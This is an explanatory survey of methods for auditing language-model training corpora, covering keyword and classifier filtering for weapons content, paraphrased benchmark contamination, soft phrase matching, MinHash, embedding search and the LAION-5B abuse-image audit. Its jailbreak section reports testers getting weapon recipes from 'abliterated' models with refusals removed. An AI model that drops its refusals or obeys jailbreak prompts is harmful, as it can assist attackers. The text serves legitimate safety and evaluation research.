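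Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. The large model did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small model reached 0.94. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.) They had designed the list to catch only some kinds of harmful text, so they left it out of this test.

Chen and colleagues then trained models on data filtered in different ways. The small classifier worked about as well alone as with the list. They suggest that the classifier was already catching most of the documents that contained the listed names. Adding the large model as a second check made the results slightly worse, even though it had scored highest in the first test. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the ones they had a language model write. The same doubt applies to any term list tested on artificial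 examples.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' term list alone achieved a 42% reduction when the answer options were shown. The models, exams and amounts of removed text differ too much for a direct comparison, but the Anthropic result shows only that one list added little to one classifier, not that term lists are useless. A developer who can afford to run a classifier on every document may not need a list, but outside auditors with only a search engine have few other methods available.

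### Does an index protect against jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues claim that indexes like theirs can ensure "jailbreak-agnostic" safety, which doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. They argue that anyone who downloads an open model can train away its refusals, so the only reliable protection is to control what it learned.

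*Deep Ignorance* supports part of this argument. The filtered models resisted hostile prompts and further training better than the unfiltered one. But when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore limits what a model knows, but a model that can search the web can still find and use such text.

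The index alone doesn't change the model. Someone has to find the dangerous documents, remove them and train a model on what remains. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues counted terms in part of the training data, but they don't report removing documents based on the results or testing a model afterward. The filters they list for the Apertus data cover copyright, site owners' opt-outs, personal data and toxic language, but not weapons.

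*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a later report on the same model family, includes a more direct test. It describes models that started from the original Apertus models and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens. Before release, testers tried to get instructions for homemade weapons from these models and from "abliterated" versions, which had been altered to no longer refuse. The tests left out biological and nuclear weapons, which the team considered beyond the reach of someone working at home.

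The altered models produced realistic-looking recipes. According to the report, none of the recipes examined was sufficient on its own or added anything to what is already on the web. The larger model also correctly answered 56.9% of the questions in WMDP, the wider exam that includes WMDP-Bio, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its developers therefore based their approval of the release on the model seeming no more useful to an attacker than a web search, not on a lack of relevant training data.

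That is a weaker kind of safety than the index paper promises, but the evidence for it comes from testing the model. A search index can help developers decide what to remove and explain a bad test result. It can't replace the test, because a corpus with no hits may still contain weapons-relevant content that the keyword list misses. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes the same limit in its own data, where a figure of 0% unsafe images depends on the program that labeled them.

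The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also considers filtering promising, but notes that the web is in many languages and that whether a text is harmful depends on context. Some developers have only started to filter for specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves methods for detecting individual harms for later.

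### Who else can search

People looking for dangerous text can also use a public index. Their task is easier than an auditor's, because an auditor wants to find nearly all the hazardous documents, while someone planning an attack may need only one. Three million hits would overwhelm an auditor but would not much hinder a person who stops at the first useful one, especially if the search engine ranks the results.

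The usual reply is that web search engines already find the same pages. O'Brien and colleagues similarly expect models that can search the web to add little to what a person could find with the same tool.

This is a good reply for pages that are still easy to find, but a weaker one for pages that their owners have deleted or that search engines no longer list, because copies can remain in a corpus for years. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues say that the book their term list is based on was freely available online and was only recently removed from search results. They also call their index "effectively an offline, curated, open web search engine". Nobody else can see the queries a user runs on a downloaded index or remove a page from its results.

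Keeping an index private gives only limited protection if the corpus is public, because anyone can download the text and scan it. A list of dangerous documents would save an attacker much more work than an index would. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents their filters had removed.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects of filtering on models of protein sequences can be reversed at relatively low cost. It therefore calls for other safeguards, such as controls on access to models or data. Its authors withheld their filtered data and trained models.

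The host of a text corpus could publish counts for everyone and show documents only to researchers it has checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for models, which could consult databases of sensitive knowledge only when working with trusted users. But restricting the documents would mean that independent auditors need the host's permission to read what they find, and without reading it they can't tell a recipe from a safety data sheet.

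## Paraphrase and soft phrase matching

Exact search also fails when the searcher knows a whole sentence but the corpus contains it in different words, even if the change is small. The sentence "Let the dough rest overnight in a cool room before baking it" has 12 words and therefore eight 5-grams. The table shows how many remain after each of three rewordings, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Rewording | What changed | 5-grams left |
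|---|---|---|
| Let the dough sit overnight in a cool place before baking it. | two words | 0 |
| Before baking it, let the dough rest overnight in a cool room. | order of the clauses | 5 |
| Keep the dough somewhere chilly until morning, then put it in the oven. | nearly everything | 0 |

An exact search for the full sentence misses all three. A replaced word breaks every 5-gram that contains it, so replacing every fifth word leaves no 5-gram intact. Similarly, replacing every 13th word leaves no shared 13-grams for a check to find.

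Shorter phrases survive rewording more often, but they can also match unrelated text. The first rewording still contains "overnight in a cool", which might also appear on a page about storing wine. The number of surviving 5-grams is also a poor measure of how much the text has changed, since the first rewording keeps as few as the third.

### Training on rephrased test questions

Models can learn from reworded text that a string check doesn't flag. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues used a strong language model to rewrite the questions of three benchmarks. They checked each new version for overlap, and if they still found a match, they had the model rewrite it again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

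One original question begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and asks what she earns by selling the eggs she doesn't use. In the new version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the answer are the same, but the two versions share no run of five words.

The team then trained models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals. The table shows the scores, in percent, of the models with 13 billion parameters.

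| Benchmark | Before | After training on rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0 | 81.1 |

On HumanEval, the small model beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0.

Yang and colleagues also tested the usual check, which looks for shared 10-grams, on 100 rewritten and 100 unrelated pairs of questions. Its F1 score was between 0.82 and 1 on word-for-word copies from three MMLU subjects, but 0 in every subject on the rewritten questions, because it flagged none of them.

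That zero is partly due to the design, since the team kept only rewordings that had passed an overlap check. The models also trained on the rewritten MMLU test 16 times, while a model in ordinary pretraining may encounter a stray paraphrase once among trillions of tokens. The experiment shows that a score can be badly inflated even when a string check finds no overlap, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

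The team also looked for accidental cases, using GPT-4 to judge the closest matches in existing training data. It found rewordings of 31 of HumanEval's 164 tasks in a four-gigabyte sample of The Stack. In the MATH benchmark, 79 of the 5,000 test problems had a counterpart in the benchmark's own training set. For example, one test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and one training problem is to find how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Some of these matches are probably coincidences. One HumanEval task, adding up the numbers from 1 to *n*, is an exercise in many beginners' courses.

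### Reworded questions in a current corpus

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for what they call semantic duplicates. A training example counts as one if it sets the same task as a test question, sets a broader task that includes it, or supplies the insight needed to solve it. They searched all the data used to tune the model and 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used embeddings to find the closest candidates and a language model to judge them.

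Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Standard checks would have removed almost none of the duplicates:

| Check | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
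| all methods combined (five for CodeForces, seven for MBPP) | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages probably understate what string checks achieve on raw data, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the corpus for test questions. The definition is also broader than paraphrase. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, a problem programmers have solved many times without seeing the benchmark. The text is equally hard for a search engine to find whether its author reworded the question or came up with it independently.

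The judge also made errors, accepting up to 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs in a sample that the researchers labeled by hand. With a hundred candidates per problem in each dataset, that could produce a false duplicate for nearly every problem, so a second model rechecked the flagged pairs. Errors at that rate can't explain the overall result for MBPP, though, because about 40% of the sampled close matches counted as duplicates.

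To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. After ten passes, three different models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than models trained without the reworded questions. The researchers used four versions of each question per 10,000 examples, based on the rate they had estimated for MBPP. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment doesn't show that real MuSR scores are inflated. The effect also varies by benchmark. In a separate experiment with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on reworded puzzles barely helped, and one kind of rewording lowered the score by more than eight points.

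Other studies disagree on how much the exact wording matters. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) put unaltered copies of MATH into pretraining data and tested the models on two modified versions. It concludes that the gains came from memorizing the text word for word, which suggests that a reworded copy would help much less. But *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained vision-language models on paraphrased questions and found that their scores were inflated. GPT-4o wrote three versions of each question, and the researchers used the one that shared the fewest 5-grams with the original.

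*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests how a model could remember a text that it saw only in varying forms. The researchers planted ten slightly different versions of a passage in the training data and measured how well they could tell that the model had memorized the original, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Ten exact copies scored 0.90. Ten versions with about a third of the tokens replaced scored 0.68, which was still higher than the 0.59 for a single exact copy.

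### Matching words by similarity

Soft matching looks for a phrase word by word, like exact search, but also accepts words of similar meaning. It relies on word vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the contexts in which the word appears. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

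$$c = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. It is 0.85 for "medal" and "medals" and 0.63 for "gold" and "bronze".

*SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) adds word vectors to an inverted index. For each query word, the program compares it with every word in the vocabulary, keeps those whose similarity is above a threshold (0.55 for English), and merges their index rows. It then looks for places where the merged rows have entries in consecutive positions. The program does the slow vector arithmetic only on the vocabulary, not on the corpus.

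On the English Wikipedia, with 3.4 billion words, a soft search took 0.098 seconds and an exact search took 0.005. For a two-word phrase about improvised weapons, the exact search found 107 matches and the soft search found 1,473. Soft search is also useful for languages with many word endings, such as Latin, in which a verb can have more than 100 forms. A search for *equus est* ("it is a horse") also found *currus fuit* ("it was a chariot"), although *est* and *fuit* share only the final "t".

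Deguchi and colleagues considered the inverted index crucial. Its rows are lists of positions, so the program can merge the rows for "gold" and "silver" into one. A suffix array stores "gold medal" and "silver medal" in different places, and the program can't combine them quickly.

But those rows grow with the corpus. If one word in twenty is "the", its row has 170 million entries for the English Wikipedia and 70 billion for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Adding the rows of similar words makes them longer still, and the program has to go through all of them. (The paper's conclusion calls the speed independent of corpus size, which contradicts its own analysis.)

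Yoneda and colleagues, a group that includes several of SoftMatcha's developers, found that the program couldn't handle more than 50 billion tokens in memory. A trillion tokens would need about 20 terabytes of memory. SoftMatcha can also read its index from disk, but one in twenty searches of 55 billion tokens took 170 seconds or longer this way.

### How SoftMatcha 2 limits the number of variants

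SoftMatcha 2 uses a suffix array, which stays fast on large corpora but needs a separate lookup for every variant of the phrase. The number of variants grows exponentially with phrase length. With 20 acceptable words in each of five positions, there are 3.2 million possible phrases.

Almost none of these phrases occur in any text, and the program avoids most of them by building the variants one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it works as follows:

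1. It lists the words similar to "olympics" and drops any that aren't in the corpus.
2. It extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", looks up the resulting two-word phrases, and drops those that don't occur.
3. It extends the surviving phrases with words similar to "medal" and checks again.

The program can drop a phrase early without missing any matches. If "olympic bronze" never occurs in the corpus, neither does any longer phrase that begins with it. It can also discard a phrase as soon as its similarity falls below the threshold, because adding words never raises the score.

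The table shows typical numbers of variants for 400 test queries on a sample of 8.6 billion tokens, with a minimum similarity of 0.5.

| Query words processed | Similar phrases | Of these, in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 446 | 149 |
| 3 | 2,623 | 137 |
| 4 | 12,513 | 64 |
| 5 | 74,976 | 49 |

For a typical five-word query, the program would have to consider about 75,000 phrases without the checks, but with them it keeps at most about 150 after each step. Stock phrases are harder because many of their variants are also common. For "play an important role in the development of", 1,040 variants remained after six words.

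### The similarity score

Let $c_i$ be the cosine between the $i$-th word of the query and the $i$-th word of the phrase in the corpus. If the two have the same number of words, their similarity is

$$\text{sim} = 1 - \log_\beta\Big(1 + \sum_i \big(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\big)\Big), \qquad \beta = 10^4.$$

An identical word has a cosine of 1 and adds nothing to the sum. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the cosines are 0.63 and 0.85, so the two terms are

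$$10^{4 \times 0.37} - 1 \approx 29.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{4 \times 0.15} - 1 \approx 3.0.$$

With the added 1, the total is about 33.2. Its logarithm to base 10,000 is 0.38, which gives a similarity of 0.62.

The worst match mostly determines the score, and the other words lower it slightly. The first SoftMatcha used only the worst match, which would give 0.63 here. Under that rule, "gold medal" and "gold medals" are equally similar to "silver medal". Subtracting every word's difference from 1 would give 1 − 0.37 − 0.15 = 0.48, but that rule heavily penalizes phrases with several small changes. Yoneda and colleagues chose $\beta$ as a compromise between the two rules.

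The program also allows extra or missing words. For each one, it multiplies the similarity by

$$e^{-v/(21.7\,m)},$$

where $m$ is the number of words in the query and $v$ measures how much information the word carries. (The constant 21.7 is for English.) Small words are cheap. "Importance of machine learning" scores 85% for the query "importance of the machine learning" and occurs 12,662 times, against 103 for the exact wording.

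The penalty rises quickly for other words. The team set it so that, in a five-word query, the word with the 50th-lowest value of $v$ multiplies the score by 0.37. This puts even an otherwise perfect match below the program's usual minimum of 0.45, so in short queries the program can add or drop a comma or an article but hardly ever a noun.

For the dough sentence, suppose that "rest" and "sit" have a cosine of 0.6, as do "room" and "place". The first rewording then scores 0.53 and appears in the results. If every replacement had a cosine of 0.6, the program would accept at most four replaced words.

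### Speed and disk space

Yoneda and colleagues tested SoftMatcha 2 on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text with 1.4 trillion tokens. In 95% of cases, a soft search took at most 278 milliseconds and an exact search took at most 0.34 milliseconds. Exact searches with infini-gram took at most 11 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

The exact search is fast because it needs only one disk access. The index stores the sorted 12-token sequences themselves, so queries can't be longer than 12 tokens. The program keeps one in every 128 to 256 sequences in memory, uses this sample to find the right part of the list, then reads that part from disk.

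Storing 12 tokens for every position would have made the index 56 terabytes. Because web text is so repetitive, storing identical sequences only once reduced this to 21.6 terabytes, including the text. That is still more than three times the size of the 6.7-terabyte corpus. Building the index took 54 hours.

The headline speeds come from short queries that a language model wrote. On the 8.6-billion-token sample, 95% of real queries from Bing users finished within 434 milliseconds, compared with 187 for the artificial ones. The program also returned only the 20 most similar phrases. An auditor would probably want more, and when the team asked for 80 phrases with a minimum similarity of 0.2, the time needed to finish 95% of queries on the full corpus rose to 5.7 seconds.

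### What soft search found that exact search missed

Yoneda and colleagues looked for contamination by splitting each of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks into runs of ten tokens. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its runs had a match in FineWeb-Edu with a similarity of 0.6 or more.

Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching added 36. The team read all 36 and judged 29 to be genuine matches. The corpus contained nearly the same wording for 18 of these and the same problem with different details for the other 11. For example, one GSM8K question is about a football team that played 22 games and won 8 more than it lost, and the corpus version is about a basketball team with 74 games and a difference of 28.

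Soft search therefore flagged about 9% more questions as contaminated. Most of the 18 near-copies differ only in a comma, an article or a single word, but at least one looks doubtful. Its matched passage is about Kennewick Man, an ancient skeleton, and shares little with the test question beyond the name of a law.

This gain is much smaller than the results for Olmo 3 might suggest, probably mainly because soft matching still requires nearly the same sentence, while Spiesberger and colleagues counted any text that sets the same task. The studies also used different corpora and benchmarks, and a simple programming exercise has far more natural duplicates than a history question.

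Another experiment tested real paraphrases. The team took sentences from a collection of 10,000 documents, had a language model reword them thoroughly, and tried to find each sentence's source document. All methods except BM25 searched for runs of four words.

| Method | Correct document ranked first |
|---|---|
| infini-gram (exact) | 65.5% |
| SoftMatcha | 74.5% |
| BM25 | 82.8% |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 84.3% |
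| SoftMatcha 2, giving rare words more weight | 85.8% |

BM25, which ignores word order and synonyms, did almost as well as SoftMatcha 2. Even exact search succeeded in two thirds of cases, presumably because the rewording left names and some short phrases intact. Such fragments are enough to identify one document among 10,000, but many of them would match unrelated pages in a corpus of billions.

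### Rewordings that remain out of reach

Soft matching compares words in order, one for one. It can find the first of the three rewordings of the dough sentence, but it misses the second as a whole because the clauses have changed places. A searcher can still find the second by looking up each clause separately, even with exact search.

The third rewording replaces "overnight" with "until morning" and "baking it" with "put it in the oven". These phrases don't match word for word, so the word vectors don't help. Yoneda and colleagues note that their method has this limit and can't match "U.S." with "United States". They suggest adding up the vectors of neighboring words but expect this to produce far more candidates. It also wouldn't find summaries, because a sentence that condenses a page of instructions has no counterpart for most of the words on that page.

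Words with similar vectors don't always have similar meanings. Opposites appear in the same contexts, so a German search for "I love books, but" also returned "I hate books", with a similarity of 54%. A word also has only one vector for all its senses, so a search for the Italian *proprietà* in the sense of ownership also found uses where it meant a characteristic.

Rare technical words are also a problem. The English version has vectors for only 400,000 words, while a web corpus contains hundreds of millions of distinct words, and the team left queries with unknown words out of its test on Bing searches. Splitting unknown words into smaller tokens works badly. When the team tried this, the Llama 2 tokenizer split "chocolate" into three pieces, and the program looked for substitutes for each piece separately. An auditor who searches for an obscure chemical name would probably get similarly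 useless variants.

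## Near-duplicate and embedding search

The third rewording of the dough sentence, "Keep the dough somewhere chilly until morning, then put it in the oven", shares only four words with the original. To find it, a search has to compare meanings. Embedding search does this approximately by turning whole passages into lists of numbers, but it takes a lot of computation. MinHash needs much less and handles the simpler job of finding near-duplicates, documents that share most of their wording.

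### How MinHash finds near-copies

MinHash treats a document as a set of shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. Shingles of five words are the same as the 5-grams of the dough example. The Jaccard similarity of two documents with shingle sets $A$ and $B$ is the share of all their shingles that occur in both:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The dough sentence and the version with its clauses swapped have eight shingles each and share five. Together they have 11 different shingles, so their similarity is 5/11, or about 0.45.

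Comparing full sets of shingles is slow, so MinHash replaces each set with a short signature. A hash function gives every shingle a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. In the dough example, each of the 11 shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number. If the shingle with that number is one of the five shared shingles, both documents keep the number. Otherwise only one document contains the shingle, and the two keep different numbers.

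With 112 hash functions, each document gets a signature of 112 numbers, which takes about 450 bytes at four bytes per number. The fraction of positions where two signatures match estimates the documents' Jaccard similarity, typically to within about 0.04.

C4's 365 million documents still form 67 quadrillion pairs. To avoid comparing them all, the program cuts each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For documents with similarity $s$, one number agrees with probability $s$ and a whole band with probability $s^r$. All $b$ bands disagree with probability $(1-s^r)^b$, so the chance that the program notices the pair is

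$$1-(1-s^r)^b.$$

With 14 bands of 8 numbers and a similarity of 0.75, $s^8$ is 0.10, and the chance of a match is $1-0.9^{14}$, or about 77%. At a similarity of 0.3, $s^8$ is 0.000066, and the chance falls to about 0.09%.

The steep drop makes the method good at finding copies but bad at finding paraphrases, since each replaced word changes five shingles. The table shows the effect on a long document, assuming evenly spaced replacements and no repeated shingles.

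| Words replaced | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.82 | 96% |
| 1 in 35 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.60 | 21% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 5 | 0 | 0% |

MinHash also misses a copied paragraph in an otherwise different page. Two pages of 1,000 words that share 100 consecutive words have a similarity of 0.05, and MinHash has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching them. An exact search for any sentence from the paragraph would find both pages.

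Shorter shingles can match text that has been reworded more heavily. If each word is a shingle, the dough sentence and its first rewording ("sit" for "rest" and "place" for "room") have a similarity of 0.71 instead of 0. But unrelated long English pages would then look similar too, because they share so many common words.

### Removing copies after the search

Even MinHash is demanding to run on a trillion tokens. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced MassiveDS, a 1.4-trillion-token collection that a language model can search while it answers questions. Much of the text came from RedPajama, whose makers had removed duplicates only within each piece, so many copies remained across pieces. Shao and colleagues estimated that removing duplicates from the whole collection with a Bloom filter would take 1.5 terabytes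 of memory and 933 processor-hours, and that MinHash would take even more.

They ran MinHash only on the 1,000 passages that each search returned. An auditor could do the same to avoid reading the same page repeatedly.

The team's rule counted two passages as duplicates if the Jaccard similarity of their 13-word shingles was at least 0.8. In a 256-word passage, changing three scattered words is enough to bring the similarity below that limit. When the team used the rule to keep test material out of its results, the rule missed near-identical passages, and the team had to add a second rule against any shared run of 32 words.

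### Turning passages into vectors

An embedding model is a neural network that converts a passage into a single vector. Its developers train it to give similar vectors to pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a page that answers it. To make a corpus searchable, a program splits the documents into passages, embeds each passage once and stores the vectors. It then embeds each query with the same model and looks for the stored vectors closest to the query's vector, usually by cosine similarity.

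A corpus the size of FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, contains about 29 billion passages of 512 tokens. If each vector takes up 1,536 bytes (768 numbers of two bytes each), the vectors need

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{512} \times 1{,}536 \text{ bytes} \approx 45 \text{ terabytes}.$$

Dividing a collection's word count by the passage length underestimates the number of passages, because most documents end partway through a passage. CompactDS, a collection described in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan et al., 2025), has 380.5 billion words. They would fill 1.5 billion passages of 256 words, but the collection has 1.9 billion passages.

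Computing the vectors is a much bigger obstacle than storing them. Infini-gram, too, would need a lot of disk space, about 105 terabytes for the same 15 trillion tokens. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) indexed the training data of Pythia, an open model trained on 207 billion tokens. The word index took 2 hours on one processor, while the vector index took 240 hours on one processor and three graphics processors. At that rate, the same machine would need about two years for 15 trillion tokens, although a developer with thousands of graphics processors could finish in a day or so.

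### Approximate nearest neighbors

Comparing a query with every vector is also slow. Reading 45 terabytes of vectors from a disk at 1,200 megabytes a second takes more than ten hours. Most systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbor search, which examines only a small part of the collection and sometimes misses vectors that a full comparison would find.

Lyu and colleagues sort the vectors into clusters and search only the clusters nearest to the query. They also compress the vectors by product quantization, which cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the position of the most similar entry in a short list of typical pieces. A full-precision vector in CompactDS takes up 3,072 bytes. It would need 64 bytes if it were cut into 64 pieces and each list had 256 entries, which is consistent with the 125-gigabyte size of the team's smaller index. The larger index uses 256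 pieces per vector and takes up 456 gigabytes. The 29 billion vectors in the estimate above would shrink from 45 terabytes to 1.9 terabytes at 64 bytes each.

Compression makes the vectors less precise, so the program first fetches up to 1,000 candidates and then reranks them with uncompressed vectors. Reranking can correct the order of the candidates, but it can't recover a passage that the first step missed.

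DiskANN, another widely used method, links each vector to some of its neighbors. A search starts at one vector in this network and keeps following links to vectors closer to the query. Most of the network stays on disk, so the machine needs less memory.

| System | Text covered | Hardware | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveDS (2024) | 1.4 trillion tokens | over 12 TB of memory | comparison with every vector |
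| CompactDS (2025) | 380.5 billion words, 1.9 billion vectors | one machine, 456 or 125 GB index in memory | clusters and compression, then exact ranking |
| DeepResearchGym (2025) | 87 million popular English web pages; over 180 million FineWeb pages | shards of up to 25 million pages | DiskANN |
| DS Serve (2026) | CompactDS, about 2 billion vectors | one machine, about 200 GB of memory | DiskANN, with optional exact ranking |

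Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the fourth system in *DS SERVE*. They report that it answers queries in under a second and handles more than 200 queries a second. They suggest using it to trace a model's answers to training text, where it could complement or outperform OLMoTrace, but their experiments test only whether the search helps a model answer exam questions.

All four are smaller than the largest exact indexes, and CompactDS is also heavily filtered. Filtering, partly with a classifier for educational value, cut its web text from 894 to 172 billion words. This makes sense for answering exam questions, but an auditor would want to see what the filter removed.

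### What approximation costs

"Recall" can mean either the share of the true nearest vectors that an approximate search finds or the share of relevant documents that it finds. The second matters more to an auditor.

Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) measured both in *DeepResearchGym*, using complex questions from Bing's search logs. They treated the pages users had clicked on as the relevant ones. A setting called $L$ controls how many candidates DiskANN keeps during a search.

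| $L$ | True 10 nearest found | True 100 nearest found | Clicked pages in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.0% | 88.7% | 78.1% |
| 300 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| 500 | 95.4% | 94.4% | 78.4% |

Searching more thoroughly recovered about half of the missing neighbors but almost none of the missing clicked pages, so the approximation explains little of the loss of clicked pages. More than a fifth of the clicked pages weren't among the 100 pages whose vectors were closest to the question's. Clicks are an imperfect label, since people click on useless pages and never see many useful ones, but a better index can't fix the ranking when the embedding model places a relevant page too far from the question.

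Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of compression by the exam scores of a language model that read the search results. The model averaged 48.3% without search, 54.1% with the smaller index and 55.1% with the larger one, so compressing the vectors four times as much lowered the average by one percentage point. This is limited evidence of how compression would affect an audit, because one good passage is enough to answer an exam question, while an auditor wants every relevant passage.

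Another of their experiments is more useful for auditors. For each question, they used the correct answer to pick the three passages from the top 100 that most helped the model. The average score on three of the exams rose from 63.0% to 71.2%. Choosing passages this way is unrealistic, but the gain suggests that the most useful passages are often in the results, well below the top.

### Semantic deduplication

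Embeddings can also find duplicates that differ in wording. SemDeDup (Abbas et al., 2023), a method for semantic deduplication, finds documents whose vectors are almost the same and keeps only some of them. It clusters the vectors first to avoid comparing every pair.

Embedding-based deduplication can remove paraphrases that MinHash leaves in place, but it requires choosing a similarity threshold. If the threshold is too loose, the program may discard the only page with a particular detail because other pages cover the same subject. An auditor has fewer repeats to read in the deduplicated corpus, but can no longer use it to count how often a point appeared in the original.

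### Keywords first, then vectors

Kusuma and colleagues combined both kinds of search to find out whether Pythia's training data contained the answers to thousands of trivia questions. Their procedure had two stages:

1. A language model picked out the names and dates in the question. Elasticsearch then fetched the documents that contained these keywords and an accepted answer, and a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read up to 100 of them to judge whether any contained the information needed.
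2. If it rejected them all, the program embedded the question and fetched the 10 passages with the closest vectors, and Llama judged those.

A question counted as unanswerable only if both stages failed. The team discarded a question if the first stage returned more than 100 documents and Llama rejected the first 100, which happened in less than 1% of cases. They limited the second stage to 10 passages because a vector search took about ten times as long as a keyword search.

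Of the 11,266 test questions, 594 (5%) were classified as unanswerable. The published totals combine the two stages, so they don't show how many answers only the vector search found.

The result depends heavily on the judge. Llama agreed with human annotators on 82.8% of the documents they checked, compared with 89.5% agreement between two people. As in the search of Olmo 3's data, the chance of a mistake also grows with the number of documents. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of unsuitable documents, a question with 100 of them would have an 87% chance of counting as answerable. A question would also be wrongly labeled unanswerable if its only answer was in the eleventh-closest passage and didn't use the keywords.

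An earlier method labeled a question unanswerable if the model never answered it correctly. According to Kusuma and colleagues, the training data contained the answer to 94.7% of those questions. A model's failure to answer is therefore poor evidence that its corpus lacks the information.

The team also built a question-answering system that found documents by vector search alone. Its score rose from 58.6 to 68.3 when they gave it the documents that the two-stage procedure identified. Part of the gain may come from removing the need to judge relevance, but vector search evidently often failed to rank the best document first.

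### The LAION-5B audit

The best-known audit to use neighbor search dealt with images. LAION-5B is a public dataset of 5.85 billion web links with captions, drawn from Common Crawl, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, examined it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with four methods:

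- perceptual hashes from Microsoft's PhotoDNA, fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image
- cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files
- nearest-neighbor queries
- classifiers

Hash matching can find only images that are on the lists of known illegal images maintained by child protection organizations. A neighbor query can return the dataset entries closest to a match, which may include unlisted illegal images. Classifiers can also flag unlisted images, but outside experts still have to confirm them.

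Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes a study that relied mainly on hash matching. The researchers didn't view any abuse content. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

Thiel reports many hundreds of instances of known CSAM, along with many new candidates that outside parties later verified. News reports give different totals, which may count different categories. Data Phoenix reports more than 1,008 links to confirmed or likely CSAM, while heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports 1,673 references. Either total amounts to roughly one entry in three to six million, far too few to find by random sampling.

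LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, replied that it had filtered for illegal content before publication. It withdrew the dataset and announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August (LAION, 2024). The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links after checking the dataset against lists from partner organizations.

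Cleaning the public version did not change copies people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), his report recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel also reports that Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 of the model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

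Someone auditing a corpus for weapons-relevant text could copy much of this design, including the arrangement that lets outside experts confirm matches. But they would first need an equivalent of the hash lists, such as a set of documents that experts have already judged dangerous.

### Where neighbor search misleads

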